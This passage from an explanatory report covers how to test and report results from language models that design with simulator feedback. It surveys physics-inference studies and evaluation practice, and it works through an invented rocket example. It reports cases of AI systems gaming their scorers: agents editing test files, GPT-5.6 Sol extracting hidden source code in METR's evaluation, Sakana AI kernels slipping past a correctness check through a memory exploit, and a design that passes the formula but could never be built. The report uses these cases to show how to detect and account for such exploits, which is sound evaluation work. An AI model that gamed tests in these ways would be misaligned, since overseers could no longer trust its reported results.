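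More training did not always help. On another set of held-out problems, the model passed 50.0 per cent after 120 updates, 73.0 per cent after 220 and 56.7 per cent after 340, while its training reward kept rising. Choosing a version by reward alone would therefore have favoured the one after 340 updates over the better one after 220. One possible cause of the decline is that training rewarded single moves in situations recorded from the untrained model, whereas the test required the trained model to complete a whole problem by itself.

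### Whether the model recovered the physics

According to Ding and Do, the formula's advantage comes from the physics in it, and "the model recovered it from reward alone". They base this on tests in which coordinate descent, with ten simulations, passed 13.3 per cent of problems from the standard starting design, 14.3 per cent from a random one and 81.0 per cent from the formula's answer. The trained model passed 76.7 per cent, which was not significantly lower than the 81.0 per cent.

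The comparison does show that training taught the model something useful. Without the formula, coordinate descent needed 30 simulations to do about as well as the trained model did in ten turns. The model may have learnt, for example, which dimension to change when the beam is too wide, and by roughly how much. Its training used about 14,000 scored proposals (220 updates of 64 each), whereas coordinate descent needs no training.

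The trained model may not have learnt the formula or anything equivalent to it. Its results look more like those of an efficient search, in which it uses each measurement to choose the next change. The formula passes 27.7 per cent of problems without revision. The model has the same targets at the start, but it never passed on its first turn. If it could calculate a good guide from the laws of optics, it should sometimes have done so immediately.

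The two methods also disagreed on 105 of the 300 problems. The search that started from the formula passed 59 that the trained model failed, and the model passed 46 that the search failed. If their successes were unrelated, two methods with these pass rates would disagree on about 100 problems. Luck near the 5 per cent limit could account for some of the disagreement, but the pattern does not support the idea that both methods rely on the same knowledge.

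Even the similarity in pass rates is uncertain. With 300 problems, the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point lead for the model to an 11-point lead for the search. The second training run passed 69.0 per cent of problems, 12 points behind the search, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

The phrase "from reward alone" also leaves out what Qwen3-8B had learnt before this training. Its earlier training data presumably included text about optics, and the rewards may have taught it to apply that knowledge. Researchers could also help to settle what it learnt by asking the model to predict a guide's beam before the simulation runs, or by altering the simulator's reflection law and seeing whether the model adapts.

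Ding and Do tested transfer on the rejected guide task, which this model had not trained on. Its pass rate rose from 18.0 to 34.0 per cent. They attribute the gain to a habit of proposing a valid shape and then refining it. That seems right, since a model that understood the guide's physics well should have come much closer to the copying rule's 96.3 per cent.

The frontier models, Claude and Gemini, may have achieved near-perfect scores by calculating good designs on the first turn or by searching very efficiently. It is unclear which, because the first-turn results cover only the 8B and 32B models.

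Their success doesn't extend to every problem in the field, either. In a separate benchmark, Ding and Do asked seven models to rebuild published instruments in the simulator from detailed specifications. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 7 of 16 tasks. Most successful attempts reproduced the original's measurements exactly, so they show accurate reconstruction more than design. One of the 16 tasks was to produce an improved design instead, and no model reached its target.

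Some of these passes could have come from memory, since the simulator includes many published instruments as example files. In four of seven attempts in an early trial, a model opened the original file with tools that the researchers allowed. Ding and Do then blocked access to these files and asked each model to write the instruments from memory. Claude reproduced one instrument but failed the corresponding task, so this kind of recall doesn't explain its seven passes.

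### Inferring physical parameters from what happens

In Guide match, the model has to reproduce a beam but need not recover the hidden guide. Because the model sets three dimensions to match two measurements, several guides will usually fit, and a pass shows that the model found one of them. Two other projects examine this kind of backward inference, in which a model observes an outcome and has to find physical values that would cause it.

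In *SimLM*, Memery, Lapata and Subr (2023) asked models to choose the height and horizontal speed of a thrown ball so that its third bounce would land within a metre of a point 50 metres away. One version of each model answered once. The other received a simulation result, criticised its answer and tried again, up to five times. The table gives the average distance from the target, in metres, when the prompt included two solved examples.

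| Model | Flat ground, one answer | Flat ground, with simulator | Wavy ground, one answer | Wavy ground, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 29.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 37.5 | 27.1 |

The simulator helped, most clearly on wavy ground, but the average error stayed far above one metre. On flat ground, the problem has a solution for every height, because the ball travels a distance proportional to the speed times the square root of the height. The models could have solved it with secondary-school physics if they had known how much speed the ball loses at each bounce.

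In a harder test, the models had to pot a ball in a simulated game of pool by choosing five values. Random shots succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 0.7 per cent of trials with one shot and in 1.1 per cent with feedback and up to three shots. At its one-shot rate, at least one of three independent shots would have succeeded in about 2.1 per cent of trials, so there is no sign that the feedback helped. Memery and colleagues also found that, in the few successful trials, the model's stated reasons for the shot were often wrong.

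These models are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. The study is still useful as an early example of the loop and of a success that didn't depend on a correct explanation.

A year later, *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2024) set a more complicated problem, in which the model has to predict which bottles and glasses stay upright when a pusher strikes their tray. The model first estimates the friction, stiffness, damping and resistance to rotation of each type of object from how objects of that type move in a separate recording. A simulator runs the scene with these estimates, and the model revises them using the difference between the simulated and recorded movements. In a further step, the model uses images to work out how the objects are arranged.

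The first version, which used 100 scenes, claimed better predictions and better property estimates than classical optimisers. A later version, *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026), gives enough detail to examine those claims separately. The table shows how accurately each method, given the true arrangement of the objects, predicted which would be upright.

| How the method chose the physical properties | Accuracy (%) |
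|---|---|
| At random | 50.8 ± 8.1 |
| Best of 30 random settings | 72.0 ± 3.5 |
| CMA-ES, a classical optimiser | 75.8 ± 4.4 |
| LLMPhy with o1-mini | 77.5 ± 3.2 |
| LLMPhy with Phi-4 | 79.8 ± 3.1 |

Trying 30 random settings and keeping the best one accounts for about three quarters of the best model's gain over a random choice. On the complete task, where the arrangement also had to be inferred from images, the paper compares 66.3 per cent for LLMPhy with 59.7 per cent for CMA-ES, but the LLMPhy result used a newer model to read the images. With the same image model, the scores were 62.0 and 59.7 per cent, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

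LLMPhy's estimates were hardly better than those of the classical optimiser, CMA-ES. Its average error was 0.30 for friction, against 0.35 for CMA-ES, and 0.32 for stiffness, against 0.33. For damping, LLMPhy's error was higher, at 2.87 against 2.67, so the paper's statement that LLMPhy consistently has lower errors is wrong for one of the four properties.

A good match doesn't guarantee correct estimates, because different values of an object's properties can produce the same movement. When a box slides to a stop on a level surface, friction exerts a force of μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of μg. The mass cancels, so no recording of the slide, however precise, can reveal how heavy the box is.

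Cherian and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an experiment with real boxes on a tray. The box they could check weighed about 18 grams. CMA-ES estimated 0.76 grams, Bayesian optimisation 49.1, and LLMPhy either 8.7 or 12.0, depending on the model. All the methods reproduced the original recording about equally well, but LLMPhy's estimates gave better predictions for pushes at other speeds.

A language model probably has a rough idea of what a small box weighs, which would keep its estimates plausible when the recording isn't enough to determine the mass. This helps in predicting new pushes, but it is different from working out the mass from the movement. The best estimate of the mass was still a third too low.

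### From simulated scenes to olympiad problems

A stricter test of general ability uses problems from outside the simulator. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, built random scenes of pulleys, springs, collisions and rockets in the MuJoCo simulator. A program turned each scene into a question with a numerical answer, such as the speed of a block after three seconds. Their method, Sim2Reason, rewards a model during training if its final answer is within 5 per cent of the simulator's.

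Most of the models trained on about 6,400 such questions. The researchers then tested them on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, without a simulator or any chance to revise.

| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.6 | 40.0 |

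Every model improved by four to eight points. On 77 problems, that is only three to six more correct answers, and the five results are not independent because all the models were tested on the same problems. The 32B model also improved on wider tests, from 34.4 to 52.3 per cent on questions from an Indian entrance examination and by 3 to 4 points on two other physics collections.

Some of the gain has little to do with physics. The same model also improved by 4.4 points on a set of mathematics problems, and the 30B model's answers grew longer as its accuracy rose. As a control, the researchers trained the 3B model on mathematics problems alone. This raised its olympiad score from 5.7 to 10.0 per cent, more than half of the gain from training on the simulated scenes. The remaining three points, equivalent to two or three problems, are the best estimate of what the physics content added.

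Prabhudesai and colleagues also filtered out questions that a model could answer correctly by a shortcut. For example, when a block slides on a movable wedge while a string pulls on both, a model can answer some questions correctly by treating the block and wedge as a single object. To find such questions, the researchers simulated simpler versions of each scene, with one part missing or two parts glued together. They discarded any question whose answer stayed the same, about 15 per cent of the total. The 3B model scored 13.2 per cent on the olympiad problems with this filter and 7.1 per cent without it.

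Like Ding and Do's admission test, the filter runs before training and removes problems that don't require the skill in question. It checks each problem separately, so it could catch a fault like the one in the bender task, where only a quarter of the problems were too easy. But it wouldn't detect a rule that works across many problems, such as copying a number from the prompt.

### Checking the explanation

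Because Sim2Reason rewards only the final number, a model can earn full marks with faulty working. One of its published examples, offered as evidence of better physical reasoning, contains such a fault. A small mass moving at 5 metres per second hits a bar that can turn about one end, and the question asks for the mass's speed after the collision. The trained model sets up the two conservation equations correctly. It then states that the bar turns at about 5.0 radians per second and concludes

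v = 5 − 1.33 × 5.0 ≈ 4.30

The middle expression equals −1.65. Solving the two equations correctly gives a rotation of 6.98 radians per second and a velocity of −4.30 metres per second, so the mass bounces back. The model chose the correct option, 4.30, from a list of four, but its printed calculation doesn't lead to that answer. The paper may have introduced the error by condensing the model's answer.

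Other researchers have found similar cases in mathematics. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a paper about training with marks for the working, describes a solution in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827 and continues on the next line with the correct value, 73. In another solution, a model makes an incorrect list of numbers whose squares happen to add up to the right total.

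Grading the steps separately from the answer exposes such cases. In *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, each step earns 1 point if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the execution is wrong, and 0 if it is wrong. Graders assess the model's own derivation, which need not follow the official solution. Under this scheme, the collision example would earn full marks for its two conservation equations and lose marks for the last step.

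Step-by-step grading needs a reliable grader, and a language model isn't always one. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that giving models the official solutions eliminated 85 per cent of the cases in which they had credited wrong answers. However, when the researchers slightly altered some official solutions to make them false, all five models marked correct work as wrong because it didn't match. Real answer keys contain errors too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical official answer.

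A simulator loop lets a team check a model's explanation without an official solution. If the model's output attributes a rocket's lower peak to heavier fins, the team can add the same weight without changing the fins and see whether the peak still drops. This tests that causal claim, but only under the simulator's physics.

A correct explanation may not describe how the model arrived at its design. The model could have chosen larger fins because similar changes had raised the score before, then written a textbook justification. Checking the physics won't reveal this, but changing the information the model receives can. In the stent study, GPT-6 Astra turned its attention to the wrong bends when the strain results were swapped, which is evidence that it was using those results. A team could similarly test the model designing the rocket by giving it a false figure for the fins' weight. If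 weight was the model's real reason, the size of the fins it proposes should change.

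## How to test and report a score-driven result

A team that has already seen its results can usually find a stopping point, a baseline or a version of the scorer that makes them look better. The team therefore has to choose all three before the loop starts.

### Write the plan first

The team should record the scorer version, the simulator-call budget, the stopping rule and the main comparison. It should save the scorer's exact code and settings, because a written description can be wrong, as RocketBench's printed weights were. The budget should count every call, including failed simulations and any runs used to tune the prompt. A stopping rule prevents the team from continuing until it gets a high score by luck. The main comparison should specify one baseline, one measure and one set of test cases. One example is the average score of the loop's final rocket minus that of a classical optimiser's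 rocket, in winds that neither search used.

The team can still analyse anything else it notices, provided it labels those results. In their study of coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) include a table that marks each result as planned, exploratory or added later. They label their analysis of keeping the best of several attempts as retrospective because they chose that rule after scoring the runs.

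After any repair to the scorer, the team gives it a new version number and rescores everything.

### Separate the cases

The loop revises designs using the revision cases, and the model may read full reports on those cases. A script then uses separate selection cases to choose among the best few designs. Because selection inflates the winner's score on those cases, the team reserves the test cases for a single evaluation of the chosen design. If the team changes the rocket after seeing the test result, it needs new test cases for the next evaluation, because the old ones have become selection cases.

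Testing on new cases doesn't expose an exploit that works on every case. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files. Held-out tests barely improved the detection of cheating, but a language-model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. A person or a model therefore has to read the solutions.

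### Inspect, then select

Inspectors receive drawings and simulated behaviour for the top designs, mixed with designs from the baseline and the middle of the ranking. They don't see the scores, where each design came from or the model's arguments for it. Each inspector works alone, marks any design that breaks a requirement and writes down why. Without the scores, inspectors can't examine a spectacular result more closely than a believable one, or excuse an odd feature because the design scored well. The designs from the middle of the ranking show how often inspectors object to ordinary designs.

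Runs should be inspected for rule violations before the best one is selected, an order Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarise as "reject first, then rank". In the coding-agent study, only 10 of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, but they included the seven highest-scoring runs. Removing the ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770.

The team then scores the remaining designs on the selection cases and freezes the highest-scoring one by saving the file and making no further changes.

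### Rescore the frozen design

The team runs the frozen design on the test cases with fresh random seeds. Some of these cases should come from the conditions in which the team will use the design. The team then repeats the runs with smaller time steps or a finer mesh.

Finally, the team scores the same file in a simulator that other people wrote, preferably one that uses a different numerical method. If the two programs disagree, the score depends on the choice of simulator, though the team doesn't yet know which program is wrong. Agreement is less reassuring if both programs take their drag figures from the same table.

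### Build one and measure it

In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) used a language model and the flight simulator OpenRocket to design four rockets. Engineers guided the design work, 3D-printed the parts and flew the rockets in May 2026. All four had a stable launch.

Two of the rockets carried altimeters. One reached 276 metres against a predicted 339, and the other reached 479 against a predicted 570. *RocketSmith* describes this as consistency between simulation and experiment, which overstates the agreement. If the predictions had been target heights in RocketBench, the errors would have lowered the scores by about 9 and 8 points. The altimeters also recorded top speeds 17 and 20 per cent below the predictions, so at least part of the error probably arose while the motors were burning. A simulator's accuracy on past flights, such as the 2 per cent that Simonds cites for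 RocketPy, doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for a newly built rocket.

Only two of the four rockets could be flown again. In one failure, the charge that releases the parachute fired after about 14 seconds instead of 10, and the sudden load broke the body apart. In the other, the body sections didn't separate, and the rocket buried itself about four metres deep. The simulated flights had shown neither problem. However, four flights are too few to estimate how often such designs fail, since two failures in four are compatible with a true rate from 7 to 93 per cent.

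| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plan written in advance | Budgets, baselines and comparisons chosen to suit the results | A badly chosen scorer or baseline |
| Unused test cases | Fitting to the revision or selection cases | Exploits that work on every case |
| Blind inspection | Missing requirements and visibly impossible designs | Faults that only a calculation would reveal |
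| Fresh seeds | Lucky random draws | Errors that are the same on every run |
| Finer resolution | Errors from coarse steps or sample points | Wrong equations |
| Independent simulator | Bugs and approximations in one program | Assumptions that both programs share, and gaps in the formula |
| Building and measuring | Errors in the physics and many omissions | Rare failures, and conditions absent on the day |

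### A worked example

In this invented example, a team uses RocketBench's altitude formula but averages each design's score over several simulated winds. Its plan allows 600 simulator calls to test 60 designs in ten revision winds each, and up to 200 more to compare the best five designs in 40 selection winds. A classical optimiser gets the same 800-call budget and the same winds. The main comparison is the difference in average score between the two final rockets over 100 test winds.

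The loop's best design, A, averages 82.9 points in the revision winds. Many teams would report this number.

Two inspectors reject design A because its parachute is more than eight metres across and would never fit in its seven-centimetre body tube. RocketBench describes a parachute only by its drag area, and the price covers only the motor and materials, so a bigger parachute adds nothing to the price. It earns points for a slower landing. It also makes the rocket drift further, but the scoring formula deducts nothing more for drift beyond 914 metres.

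| Design | Average in 10 revision winds | Average in 40 selection winds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82.9 | rejected |
| B | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| C | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| D | 79.1 | 77.2 |
| E | 78.8 | 76.0 |

The team freezes C. C's scores in the 100 test winds average 77.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0. The standard error of the average is 3.0 / √100 = 0.3, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 76.5 to 77.7.

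The reported score is therefore 77.1, which is 5.8 points below the best score in the loop. Rejecting the exploit lowers the score by 3.4 points, from 82.9 to 79.5, and flying C in new winds lowers it by another 2.4.

Halving the time step changes the average by only 0.1. A second simulator computes more drag, so the rocket peaks about 6 per cent lower and scores 74.4. That score lies outside the interval, which covers only chance differences between winds, so the team has to report both figures.

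The optimiser's rocket averages 75.6 in the test winds, 1.5 points less than C. Both rockets flew in the same winds, so the team can calculate the difference in each wind. These differences have a standard deviation of 2.0, which gives an interval of 1.1 to 1.9 points for the average difference. C still leads by 1.3 points in the second simulator, so the ranking is more secure than either score.

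So far, the team has evidence about only two rockets, which is too little to compare the methods that produced them. Suppose it repeats the whole procedure nine times, and the final scores of all ten runs average 75.8 with a standard deviation of 2.0. A claim about what the loop typically achieves should use that average, with an interval of 74.4 to 77.2. To compare the methods, the team would also have to repeat the optimiser's search.

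### How much identical runs differ

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured this variation directly. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether an American flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent had up to 40 experiments to improve it, using labelled flights from 2005 and 2006. The researchers scored the final programs on another million flights from 2006 that no agent had seen. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing scores 0.5. The starting program scored 0.715.

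The researchers combined three agents with two language models and ran each pairing 52 times under fixed settings. Among runs that kept to the rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. The researchers also compared pairings that used the same model, averaging three runs of each, and the weaker pairing scored better in 28 to 44 per cent of the possible draws.

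Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from the agents' work. The service that supplied the models may also have changed during the study, which can happen to any team that uses a hosted model.

To estimate how many runs a comparison needs, they used a standard approximation:

runs per arm ≈ 16 · (s / g)²

An arm is one of the methods being compared, s is the standard deviation between runs, and g is the difference to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In the invented rocket example, s = 2.0 and g = 1.5, so each method needs about 28 runs.

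In another part of the study, the same three agents used a larger model, and their average score rose by 0.0091, or 0.87 of the standard deviation between runs. By the formula, detecting a gain of that size takes about 21 runs per arm. The study had roughly 150, enough to detect it clearly. If a team had run each model only once, the smaller model would have had a 28 per cent chance of scoring higher.

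When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from 2007, the larger model's advantage fell to 0.44 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 82 runs per arm (16 / 0.44²). Halving a difference relative to the noise quadruples the number of runs needed.

### Results on the next year's flights

The 2007 test also reduced the agents' other gains.

| Measure (AUC) | Unseen 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
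|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three attempts | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained on the 2007 flights. No rule-abiding program did worse than the starting program on the 2006 flights, but 33 of 446 did on the 2007 flights. The starting program's score rose slightly to 0.718, so the later flights weren't harder for it.

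Scores on the unseen 2006 flights did not reveal this. For runs of the same pairing, those scores ranked the programs almost exactly as scores on the agents' own evaluation flights did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The rank correlation between 2006 and 2007 scores was only 0.38. Testing on held-out flights from 2006 could show that the programs worked on other flights from that year, but not that they would work as well a year later.

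Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka didn't test why the gain shrank, and they studied only one task, so the one-third figure may not apply elsewhere. A rocket team can run a similar check by recording winds in the season after the search.

### How the treatment of exploits changes a headline

When a model cheats in some runs, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, showed how much this decision matters in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measured the model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

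METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with this set-up.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
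| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating runs as failures, so 11.3 hours is the most natural figure to compare with those of earlier models. That figure will be too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can pass by any means, including cheating. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three treatments.

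Even a few exploits can change a score substantially. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an earlier METR evaluation of the model o3, in which 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks involved cheating. If METR had counted those as successes, o3's score would have been well above that of human experts. A team should decide in advance how to score exploits, use that rule for the headline result and also publish the results under the alternatives.

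### How outsiders corrected Sakana AI's claims

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models write and revise kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. A scorer compared each kernel's output with that of a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and measured the kernel's speed. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) claimed speed-ups of up to 381 times on certain operations and a median of 1.34 times across 250 tasks. They also released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset.

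Outsiders who analysed the work couldn't confirm the speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found a memory exploit that let them avoid the correctness check. Later that month, Sakana AI acknowledged the exploit, said the system could find others, and apologised (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). According to the same article, the company had already discarded some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run, so its own inspection had caught one exploit but missed another.

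Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark that supplied the tasks, lists a similar exploit. A kernel that computes nothing can pass because the checker reads its output from reused memory, which may still contain the correct answer.

In September 2025, the company published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. Excluding tasks with exploitable flaws reduced this to 1.49 times, removing about three quarters of the apparent gain. This was a new experiment rather than a remeasurement of the original kernels. The new scorer varies the starting values and input settings, whereas the old one tested each kernel on a single input configuration.

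The 381-fold figure was also a maximum, which a single exploit can produce. The median of 1.34 was much less vulnerable, because only exploits on many tasks could change it substantially.

Outsiders could find the fault because Sakana AI had published the kernels as well as their scores. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) later used the same archive for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the kernels marked as correct were reviewed from the fastest down until one was found that neither exploited the benchmark nor merely called PyTorch.

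### When keep-best selection is legitimate

Keep-best selection is legitimate when users of the method will have the same scorer. *CudaForge* (2025), a study of kernel generation, reports the fastest correct kernel among all the candidates for each task and states this rule. A user can generate the same number of kernels, run the same correctness tests and time them on the same type of chip, so selection is part of the method they would use.

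The early self-correction experiments that stopped when the model reached the correct label fail this condition, because a user who already had the answer wouldn't need the model. The number of attempts also has to be realistic, because a user who can make only three shouldn't expect the best result of sixty.

Even when it is legitimate to select by score, the winning score can overstate performance. The rocket team can run its simulator before every new build, so it may choose the best of 60 designs. But it can't run the simulator with the actual wind of a future launch day, so it has to report a score from winds it hasn't already used. A separate test is unnecessary only when the scorer is exact, such as a proof checker.

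### What to report

The right-hand column completes the report for the invented rocket.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts and simulator calls | Every proposal and call, including failures | 60 designs and 760 calls per run, from a budget of 800; 100 test calls per final rocket in each simulator |
| Selection rule | How the final design was chosen, and from how many | Highest average in 40 selection winds among four designs that passed inspection |
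| All runs | The number of runs, their average and their spread | Ten runs, average 75.8, standard deviation 2.0 |
| What the model could see | Scoring code, test cases, feedback and stored files | The scoring code and full results for the ten revision winds |
| Exploits found | What they were, how the team found them and how it counted them | One oversized parachute, found by inspectors; design rejected |
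| Changes to the scorer | Each version, and which scores it produced | None during the runs; the next version will limit parachute size |
| Baselines | No-model methods and feedback controls, with their budgets | Classical optimiser with the same budget, one run, 75.6; no feedback control |
| Results outside the loop | New cases, finer resolution, second simulator, physical tests | 77.1 in new winds, 77.0 with finer steps, 74.4 in the second simulator; not built |

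The claim "Our model learnt from simulator feedback to design better rockets than classical optimisation, with a score of 82.9" would be overstated. That score belongs to a rocket nobody could assemble, the optimiser ran only once, and the team never tested the loop without feedback.

The evidence supports a narrower claim: "The first of ten runs produced a rocket that averaged 77.1 points in 100 simulated winds not used in that run (95 per cent interval 76.5 to 77.7) and 74.4 in a second simulator. The rocket scored 1.5 points more than one from a single run of a classical optimiser with the same budget. The ten runs averaged 75.8. Nobody has built or flown the rocket."
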